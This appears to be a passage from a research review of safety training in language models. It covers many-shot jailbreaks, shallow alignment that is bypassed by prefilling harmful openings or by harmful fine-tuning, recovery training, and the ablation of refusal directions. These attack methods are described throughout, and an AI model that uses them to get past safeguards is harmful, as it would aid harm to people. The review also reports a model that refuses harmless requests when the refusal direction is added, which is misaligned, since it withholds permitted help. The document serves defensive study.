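Anil and colleagues had studied the same kind of prompt in 2024, using a power law instead of a Bayesian formula. They measured the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, which fell roughly as $Cn^{-\alpha}$ with $n$ examples. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ and an intercept that depends on $C$. They found that standard safety training tended to increase the number of examples needed but didn't stop the method from working. According to Ackerman and Panickssery's summary of this work, fine-tuning changed only the intercept.

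A higher intercept can still give considerable protection. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling $C$ means the prompt needs four times as many examples to make the reply equally likely. But if the slope is unchanged, a long enough prompt would overcome that protection.

Ackerman and Panickssery showed that training can also change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, some of which showed an appropriate reply after a long series of bad ones. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so adding examples to the prompt no longer made an insult more likely. The slopes were also slightly positive on two sets of harmful requests that the training had not used. On held-out requests from the set it had used, the slope stayed negative, at −0.011. They extrapolated that prompting with bad examples would begin to work on these requests at about 256 examples, which would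 take roughly four times as much text as the model could read.

The fine-tuned model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. It had therefore become less responsive to bad examples in particular. This was supervised fine-tuning aimed at one type of prompt, so it doesn't show what ordinary preference optimization does. But it does show that training after pretraining can change how quickly a model updates on its prompt.

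The mixture model doesn't support equating the intercept with the prior and the slope with the rate. Suppose the bad component always gives the harmful reply and the good one never does. If the log-odds against the bad component start at $L$ and fall by $d$ with each example, the negative log-probability of the reply after $n$ examples is $\ln(1+e^{L-dn})$. The table covers $L=4$ with $d=1$, $L=8$ with $d=1$, and $L=8$ with $d=2$.

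| Examples | Before training | Prior lowered (L = 8, d = 1) | Log-odds doubled (L = 8, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 6.00 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 4.02 | 0.69 |

Between one example and two, the number falls by 30% before training, by 14% with the lower prior, and by 33% with doubled log-odds. Equal percentage falls give equal slopes on logarithmic axes, so lowering only the prior flattens the line, while doubling the log-odds raises it and barely changes its early slope. A study could therefore find that training changed only the intercept even though the rate had doubled. Real curves are messier than this, but an unchanged slope is not good evidence that the rate stayed the same.

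### Other tests of updating

The most convincing support for something like Bayesian updating comes from an experiment that changed a model's internal state as well as its prompt. In the persona experiments described earlier, Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations that pushed it toward or away from the persona. They predicted that steering would act like a change of prior and that examples would act like evidence, so that the two would simply add:

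$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+am+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $b$ is the prior, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $\gamma$ set the sizes of the two effects. A positive $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less.

The formula predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths that were not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to take over, with a correlation of 0.97. A small change in steering or in the number of examples could change behavior suddenly, as the mixture model predicts near the crossover.

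However, the formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The main results also come from a model that had already been tuned, so they don't show whether tuning changed its prior, its rate or both.

But the formula does matter for the conjecture, because if later examples count for less, a lower prior gives more protection than it would in Theorem 1. With $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, changing $b$ from −4 to −8 raises the crossover from 16 examples to 64, whereas the crossover would only double if every example counted equally.

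The layout of a prompt can also change a model's answers in a way that looks like a change of prior. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them what share of the texts came from AI. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds that a text came from AI by $\ln 16$, or about 2.77, without changing how well the model tells the two kinds of text apart.

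The base version of Gemma 3 roughly followed this pattern. Changing the share shifted its bias toward one answer by 1.67 on a standard scale, and its ability to tell the texts apart by only 0.09. But swapping the order of the two answers shifted the bias by 1.27, even though the order carries no information about who wrote the text. The same problem could affect any comparison between a base model and a tuned one if their prompts are formatted differently, as they were in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

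Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, suggest that further training can change more than a model's prior. They trained small models to predict labels for 16 positions. The labels usually followed a simple rule with one cutoff, but sometimes followed a richer rule with two. In both cases, 8% of the labels were flipped at random. In further training, the choice of data changed the models' prior for the richer rule, while the choice of objective changed how sharp their predictions were. The response that this training suppressed could still be read from the models' internal states and was largely recoverable.

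If preference optimization works similarly, asking whether it changes the prior *or* the rate is too simple, because sharpening changes both. However, these models were tiny and predicted labels instead of writing text, so they are only loosely comparable to chatbots.

There is also evidence that tuning can make a model respond more strongly to certain text in its prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with someone's opinion about the answer, then measured the influence of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Among early heads, which carry the stated opinion, the ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The components that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

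This resembles the effect that Wolf and colleagues propose, because the same words in a prompt influence the model more after tuning. But assistants are trained both to take users' views into account and to resist requests for harmful behavior, so a model that becomes more sensitive to a user's opinion about a quiz question may not become more sensitive to insults or examples of harmful replies.

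### Why two studies disagree about the rate

Wolf and colleagues estimated that the rate was about five times higher in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version, whereas Arora and colleagues inferred that the rate had stayed about the same in Llama 3.1. The two studies examined different models and measured different quantities.

Wolf and colleagues measured how quickly a model's continuations came to resemble those of a copy fine-tuned to misbehave. This measure counts every difference between the two, including tone, vocabulary and formatting, so a chat model could quickly pick up the copy's blunt style while still declining to share its opinions. Arora and colleagues measured the probability of the demonstrated response itself, which is closer to what the conjecture is about. They also fitted the prior and the rate as separate terms. In Wolf and colleagues' measure, a steep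 fall in divergence may only reflect a large initial distance.

The prompts also contained different kinds of evidence. Wolf and colleagues put undesired statements inside the user's turns, while Arora and colleagues used examples in each model's chat format, which look more like a record of the assistant's earlier replies. Chat training teaches models to treat user and assistant text differently, so it could change the rate for one and not the other, and a model may not have a single value of $d$.

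The next table shows how each possible change would affect the crossover, starting from a model that reaches it after three sentences. The numbers are illustrative.

| Effect of training | ln(1/w) | d | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 2 | 3 sentences |
| Lower prior only | 12 | 2 | 6 sentences |
| Sharpening | 12 | 4 | 3 sentences |
| Lower prior, rate five times higher | 12 | 10 | 1.2 sentences |
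| Lower rate only | 6 | 0.5 | 12 sentences |

Only the fourth case supports the conjecture. Wolf and colleagues' estimate would imply that case if the rate really increased and the log of the prior changed by a smaller factor. If Arora and colleagues are right, training lengthens the trigger. Their result deserves more weight because it tracks the behavior directly, but it leaves the rate uncertain enough that sharpening remains possible.

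Neither comparison of real models isolates preference optimization, because the tuned versions had also gone through SFT. A better test would compare one model immediately before and after preference optimization, using identically formatted prompts and recording the log-odds of the behavior after each added example. The prompts would need to range from short enough to show the starting odds to long enough to reach the crossover in both versions.

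## Safety training that acts mainly on the first tokens

Safety training can make a model less likely to begin a harmful reply, or less likely to continue one it has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the training mostly changes how replies begin. They call training "shallow safety alignment" if it changes a base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

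### The opening and the continuation

Suppose that every harmful reply to a request $x$ starts with a compliant opening, such as a sentence agreeing to help. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{harmful reply}\mid x)=P(\text{opening}\mid x)\times P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid x,\text{opening}).$$

Training can make the product very small by reducing only the probability of the opening. In the table, which uses invented numbers, shallow training cuts that probability a thousandfold but leaves the probability of the continuation at 0.9, while deeper training reduces both.

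| | Before training | Shallow training | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a compliant opening | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Probability of a harmful continuation after it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Harmful replies to the plain request | 45% | 0.045% | 0.0015% |
| Harmful replies when the opening is already in place | 90% | 90% | 3% |

How much shallow training helps depends on how much control the user has over the model's reply. A user who can only repeat the request would need about 1,540 attempts for an even chance of a harmful reply, up from one or two without the training. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass the training entirely by writing the start of the reply and letting the model continue. In this example, the safeguard is brittle and the harmful behavior is as persistent as it was before the training.

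### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues compared the base versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their chat versions. Their main test set was HEx-PHI, which contains 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

They first measured where in a reply the chat and base models differ. They paired each request with a harmful answer, written by a copy of GPT-3.5 that had lost its safeguards through fine-tuning. At each position in the answer, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so given the start of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

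Low divergence alone doesn't show that the chat model would go on to write something harmful, so the researchers tested this by fixing the first tokens of the reply to match the harmful answer and letting the model finish. The chat version of Llama gave harmful replies to almost none of the requests with no tokens fixed, but to 42.1% with five tokens fixed and 57.0% with forty.

The reverse test shows how much a refusal depends on its first words. The base version of Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 5.4% when its reply had to begin with "I cannot fulfill". The same opening reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 2.7%. Both models had evidently learned to finish a refusal during pretraining, so safety training could achieve a great deal just by teaching them to start one. The chat version of Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the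 requests.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens produced the largest gradients, and their probabilities moved furthest from those of the original chat model. We would expect harmful replies to increase this quickly if the safeguard consisted of a few token probabilities. This result is weaker evidence than the fixed-opening test, though, because the updates could also have changed how the model responds to harmful requests in general.

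### Why training settles on early tokens

Qi and colleagues suggest why this happens at each stage of training. In SFT, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes a refusal that begins with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model nearly always opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces harmful continuations that the reward model could penalize.

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that RLHF trains a token only to the extent that the choice of that token changes how harmful the finished reply will be on average, given the tokens so far. If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the reply will be, later tokens receive no training signal.

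In the example above, the opening almost determines whether a reply is harmful. Before training, the variance in whether a reply is harmful is $0.45\times0.55$, or about 0.25, and the choice of opening accounts for 82% of it. The signal for the continuation weakens further as compliant openings become rarer, because it is an average over the replies the model writes, and after shallow training only one in 2,000 of them has a compliant opening.

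Young concludes that shallow alignment is "the optimal solution" to the standard objective, so better optimization or more data would not help. This follows only if the opening fully determines whether the reply is harmful. Suppose a reply can open compliantly and still turn harmless, as one in ten does in the example, and that such a reply earns the same reward as a plain refusal. If the reward gap is large enough to divide the odds of a harmful reply by 1,000, the ideal solution reduces the probability of a harmful continuation from 90% to about 0.9%. A shallow model would then fall short of the ideal solution, because training no longer provided a useful signal before the model reached it.

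The explanation for DPO is different, because it trains on fixed pairs in which the rejected response can contain a complete harmful answer. Its loss depends on the log-probability of each whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Lowering the log-probability of the rejected response's first token by 10 reduces the loss as much as lowering that of 100 tokens by 0.1 each, so the loss does not favor spreading the change across the response.

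In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers both SFT and DPO. After the first few tokens of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest. A probability $p$ close to 1 is hard to move because its sensitivity to the token's score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. They prove that, under this condition, training changes mainly the early tokens.

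The proof assumes that the base model becomes nearly certain of each later token. When Lyu and colleagues measured this in two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but reached only about 0.5, where a probability is most sensitive. They therefore treat the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The theorem also applies only to a limited number of training steps of limited size, so it does not rule out deeper changes from longer training.

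Other kinds of training also change the early tokens most. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained a model with DPO on general preference data and found the same decline in KL divergence from the starting model over the course of a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without human preferences. On average, the training changed the start of a response most, the middle least and the end slightly more than the middle, though individual responses varied widely. The first tokens often commit a model to an approach, so it isn't surprising that many kinds of training act on them.

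### Supervised fine-tuning compared with preference optimization

In theory, SFT and preference optimization should both act mainly on the first tokens. Lyu and colleagues' theorem supports this. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that any autoregressive training produces stronger gradients for early tokens, whether the method is SFT, RLHF or DPO.

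The main experiment comparing DPO with SFT seems at first to favor SFT. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used each method to further train two safety-trained chat models on about 400 harmful requests. They then started each reply with the first 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 54.7% before the extra training, 21.0% after DPO and 7.1% after SFT. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 34.6%, 6.0% and 1.0%. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while SFT had a larger and more even effect across token positions.

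But this version of SFT used recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. They improved every method, though DPO less than SFT. Without them, SFT also acts mainly on the first tokens. After Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further SFT on ordinary refusals, it still gave harmful replies in 75% to 84% of cases when the opening of its reply was fixed. The training data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice between SFT and preference optimization.

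Zhao and colleagues also identify a weakness in DPO itself. The gradient of its loss shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so the loss nearly stops raising the probability of the refusal once the probability of the harmful answer has fallen far enough. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of the reference refusals a lower probability than the original model had, which resembles likelihood displacement. Harmful replies after a fixed opening still fell by more than half, so the model did not become more compliant overall. DPO and SFT also performed about equally well against adversarial suffixes found on the original model, reducing the attack success rate for Llama from 30.7% to 13.3% and 14.3% respectively.

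### Whether harmful replies became easier to reach

A safeguard is brittle if it fails once the opening of a compliant response is in place. But preference optimization has made the behavior easier to reach only if the trained model complies more than the untrained one under the same conditions, or complies after less text. The available comparisons suggest the opposite.

In Qi and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama gave harmful replies 57.0% of the time when the first forty tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, while the base version gave them 68.6% of the time with none supplied. The base version reached that rate without fine-tuning, so the fact that six fine-tuning updates defeated the chat version's safeguard doesn't show that harmful replies were easier to reach in the chat version than in the base version.

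Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, provide a more direct comparison because their "before" and "after" models differ only in DPO. They took three models with the built-in safeguards removed and trained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The table shows the share of harmful replies, averaged over three test sets for plain requests.

| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after DPO | Opening fixed, before | Opening fixed, after DPO |
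|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 22% | 88% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 38% | 89% | 60% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 74% | 10% | 82% | 34% |

DPO helped less when the opening was fixed, as expected if it acts mainly on early tokens. But it still helped a good deal, so it also changed the continuation. In the unsafe responses, DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3 each, making a typical token about 27 times less likely. A model could avoid those exact words and still write something equally harmful, but the fixed-opening results suggest that some of the change was a real reduction in harm.

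These results also conflict with one of Young's predictions. The theorem allows training on early tokens to change later ones as a side effect, because all positions share the same weights, but it implies that this would not make the model better at recovering from a harmful start. These models apparently did get better at it. However, they had already had chat training, unlike pretrained base models, and removing the safeguards may have left some capacity to refuse that DPO could easily restore.

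Shallow training might also explain the steep slope that Wolf and colleagues took as a hint for their conjecture. In the invented example, the evidence that a compliant opening gives for a harmful reply rises from 2.4 nats before shallow training to 9.9 nats afterwards, but reaching 90% takes just as much text. The opening is part of the model's reply, whereas Wolf and colleagues put their undesired text in the user's turns. The explanation would therefore apply to their measurement only if both kinds of text have similar effects.

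A user who cannot write the start of the model's reply must find a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely. Searches for adversarial suffixes usually look for text that raises the probability of such an opening. Shallow training lowers that probability on plain requests, so these searches start from a lower probability. The training could still make the behavior easier to reach if it made the opening more sensitive to some prompts. Tests that supply a fixed opening can't detect this, because they don't require a prompt to produce it.

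### Training models to recover

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, a situation that ordinary data leave out. Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately half the time and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

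| Test on HEx-PHI | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 10 tokens fixed | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| First 20 tokens fixed | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst reply across many randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Qi and colleagues ran a new suffix search against each model instead of reusing old suffixes, which makes the improvement on suffixes informative. The gain was smaller than with a fixed opening, but it shows that making the continuation safer also helps against an adversary who attacks through the prompt. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the safeguard.

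Young's theory includes a formula for a similar remedy, which adds a penalty whenever the model fails to start recovering after a harmful opening. If the base model would recover at some position with probability $p_0$, the ideal probability after training with a penalty of strength $b$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+b\right).$$

The penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery, just as a reward gap does for whole responses. If the base model has a 1% chance of recovering ($p_0$ = 1%), a penalty of $b$ = 5 raises that chance to 60%. If the base model would recover only once in a million times, raising the chance to 50% takes a penalty of almost 14. Young notes that the penalty needed deep into a harmful answer may be too large to be practical. Young has not tested the method.

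Kumar and colleagues extended the effect of DPO beyond the first tokens without using recovery examples. They sorted the preference pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages, measuring the KL penalty in each stage from the model produced by the previous one. With the opening fixed, harmful replies fell to 29% for Llama-3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Yi-1.5-9B. The average reduction in log-probability for tokens 20 to 100 of an unsafe response grew from 3.3 to 9.0. Updating the reference model also lets the trained model move further from where it started, so the order of the examples may explain only part of the gain. Still, the result shows that preference optimization can affect more than the first tokens.

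### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could also protect the early tokens directly. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that reduces a token's gradient as its probability rises above the original model's. The reduction is strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. For example, once fine-tuning has raised a token's log-probability by 2, its gradient has about 4% of the normal weight for the third token and 90% for the thirtieth.

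After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the chat version of Llama gave harmful replies to 88.9% of requests with the ordinary objective and 4.6% with the protected one. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The protected objective also limited accidental damage. Fine-tuning Llama to summarize dialogues raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary objective, but only to 3.2% with the protected one. Summarization performance was almost the same with both objectives, but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 37.4% with the protected objective, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary one. The protected objective does not restrain someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can choose any objective.

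### Whether the added depth holds

Recovery training works best in situations that resemble the training examples. Lyu and colleagues repeated it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with examples that always used the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When they tested the model with a fixed harmful opening, the attack success rate was 3.8% for 25 tokens and 20.9% for 100. The model recovered less well when the harmful text came later in the reply, after it had begun to refuse, and the rates rose to 18.4% and 34.3%.

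Training with harmful text at varied positions reduced the rates for later text to between 2.7% and 5.9% and left the rates for fixed openings about the same. It also cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes to 2.5%, from 34.5% in the original chat model. Each fix has so far worked well on the gap that motivated it, but it is unclear how many other gaps remain, and multi-turn attacks seem to be one. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, recovery training reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 52.1% to 51.1%. Their best method, which also trained the model away from harmful answers and put more weight on the tokens that begin a refusal, reduced it to 44.7%.

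Two studies appear to disagree about how well a model's activations signal harm after a harmful opening. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests at the start of the reply. After a fixed compliant opening, the probe's accuracy fell to slightly above chance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness became clearer as the response went on when the probe read the activations at a newly inserted marker for the start of an assistant's turn. The signal was much weaker at ordinary tokens in the response.

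The results are compatible if the model still encodes the harm, but no longer in a form that affects the next token. That would help explain why a few hundred recovery examples are enough, since they would only have to connect existing information to a refusal.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first tokens of the output are no longer the first tokens of the answer. *STAR-S* (2026) adapts recovery training to such models. It gives the model a flawed start to its reasoning and trains it to continue by applying safety rules, without training it to reproduce the flawed part.

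Safety training on reasoning examples doesn't help all models equally. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that one such dataset improved a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 much more than a model from the Granite family. This is probably because DeepSeek-R1 generated the examples, so their style already suited models derived from it.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) measured the depth of safety training in a model that assesses a request, states a decision, and then replies. The KL divergence between versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared afterwards. The study concludes that this design removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. But overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe to match, so the decision now plays part of the role that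 the first words of a refusal play in an ordinary chatbot. The training also made the reply itself more resistant, which suggests that the safeguard no longer depends on the decision alone.

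## Refusal directions inside the model

Someone with a model's weights can change its internal calculations directly, without changing the prompt or the start of the reply. In many chat models, one such change removes nearly all refusals. These experiments study the smallest internal edit that removes refusals, but they are also relevant to prompts, because a prompt can affect a reply only through the same internal calculations.

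### How researchers find the direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers updates. The list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one. We can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties, such as whether a statement is true.

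Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They calculated this difference at every layer and at several token positions after the request, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least.

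Suppose that activations had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference, $r = (4, 0)$, gives the refusal direction, which runs along the first number. Removing this direction from a harmful request's activations of (6, 3) leaves (0, 3). Adding $r$ to a harmless request's activations of (1, 2) gives (5, 2), which looks like a harmful request. Removal replaces the activations $x$ with $x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, so the edit reaches the whole calculation even though it affects only one dimension out of thousands.

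### What happens when the direction is added or removed

The experiments covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, refused 95% of them before the edit and 1% after it, and the share of its replies that a judge model considered safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

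The edit did little other damage. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one percentage point on average, although accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell consistently. The edited Llama model could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the edit does not work simply by blocking the opening words of a refusal, which are central to shallow safety alignment.

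Seven of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization. The other six, from the Qwen and Yi families, had only been fine-tuned, and they also depended on a single direction for refusal. This kind of brittleness therefore doesn't require preference optimization.

One comparison even favors Llama 2, a preference-tuned family. On the HarmBench requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt, which instructs it to answer safely, and 79.9% without it. The edited Qwen 7B complied about equally often with and without its own system prompt (79.2% and 74.8%). Giving Qwen the Llama prompt hardly reduced its compliance, so the prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Apparently, something in Llama 2 other than the refusal direction can still prevent harmful replies when the model is instructed to answer safely. But the two families differ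 in too many ways for us to attribute this to preference optimization.

### Whether the direction exists before tuning

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for each chat model's refusal direction in the corresponding base model. They measured the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) between that direction and each model's activations. In all four pairs of models, the similarity was much higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, in both the base and chat versions. They concluded that tuning probably uses an existing feature instead of building a new one.

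Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, started from the other end. They extracted a separate direction from each version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the base model's direction had very little similarity to those of the tuned models. They then removed each direction from the tuned models and counted refusals of harmful requests:

| Direction removed | Refusals by the SFT model | Refusals by the Instruct model |
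|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| The base model's | 99% | 95% |
| The SFT model's | 79% | 36% |
| The Instruct model's | not reported | 1% |

The base model's direction was nearly useless in the Instruct model. Transfer was also poor in Gemma-2-9B, where removing the base model's direction reduced refusals only from 98% to 87%. Du and colleagues also describe the transfer as unsuccessful in Qwen-1.5-0.5B, but removing the base model's direction there reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction.

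These findings are compatible with Arditi and colleagues' account. A base model can contain the feature that will later control refusal without relying on it. Its activations may also differ between harmful and harmless requests in many other ways, and the average difference mixes them all. In the base Llama model, adding its own direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so the direction could cause refusals. But removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, so those few refusals hardly depended on it. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which a tuned model's refusal direction did work in the base model. Tuning seems to change which existing features control refusal, or how strongly.

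The method transfers well for other properties, such as truthfulness. Du and colleagues used a truthfulness direction to flip a model's judgments of true and false statements, and the base model's direction worked about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own.

One result in the table hints that preference optimization might increase brittleness. Removing the SFT model's direction had a far greater effect on the Instruct model, which has also had preference training, than on the SFT model itself. But the Instruct model wasn't built from this SFT model, which comes from the Tülu 3 project. Meta made the Instruct model with its own data. The weak effect on the SFT model could also mean that the search missed a better direction. This is weak evidence about preference optimization, because the edit easily disabled refusals in Arditi and colleagues' models that were fine-tuned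 without preference training.

### One direction or several

More than one direction may be involved in refusal, even though removing one is enough to stop it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left replies to harmless requests unchanged.

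Researchers have found cones of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions, with weights of zero or more. Cones with up to five dimensions affected refusal in all the models tested, though the weakest directions were less effective in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

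Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second one perpendicular to it often became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between combine information from both. They defined a stricter condition: removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful replies, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the average-difference direction. This is good evidence for several partly separate mechanisms, although every search used the same target replies and may have missed other mechanisms.

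Refusal can be fragile even when several mechanisms contribute to it. Suppose five features each add 1 to an internal refusal score, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 4.5, removing any one feature stops the refusal, whereas if it is 0.5, all five must be removed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that current models resemble the first case, because removing one direction is often enough to stop refusal, however many others there are. They call such models "fail-open".

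It is also unclear what the direction represents. Models tend to refuse harmful requests, so an average over those requests can't separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and they cite earlier studies by Zheng and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues that treat harmfulness and refusal as distinct. Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction.

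If both results hold generally, a prompt can succeed even when the model recognizes the harm, as long as that recognition doesn't lead to a refusal. This fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) that signs of harm remain readable well into a harmful reply. A cleaner test would compare harmful requests that a model refuses with equally harmful ones that it answers, so that only the refusal differs.

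### What DPO leaves in place

Refusal experiments usually start from finished chat models. Work on toxic language comes closer to isolating the effect of preference optimization, because researchers can examine the same model before and after DPO. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

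Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons, and an active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the activations. Lee and colleagues identified neurons whose vectors promote insults and obscenities, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and every part of the model, including the toxic vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less.

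To check that DPO had only bypassed the capability, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They suggest that the KL penalty explains why the changes were small and widespread. This is plausible, but the penalty restricts the model's output probabilities and limits weight changes only indirectly.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, later corrected part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which examined GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the activity of the most toxic neurons in each original model to its level after DPO, without changing anything else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241.

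Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction. Some of the helpful changes strengthened neurons that suppress toxic language, which the earlier account had left out. The vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between their values before and after training, which still supports the finding that DPO leaves them in place.

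The edit returned GPT-2 medium to about the level of toxicity it had before DPO, when it needed no edit. So the survival of the machinery doesn't mean toxicity is easier to reach than before. To test whether DPO made the model more sensitive to the edit, researchers would have to apply the same edit to the original model and compare the increases in toxicity.

### Training refusal to survive the edit

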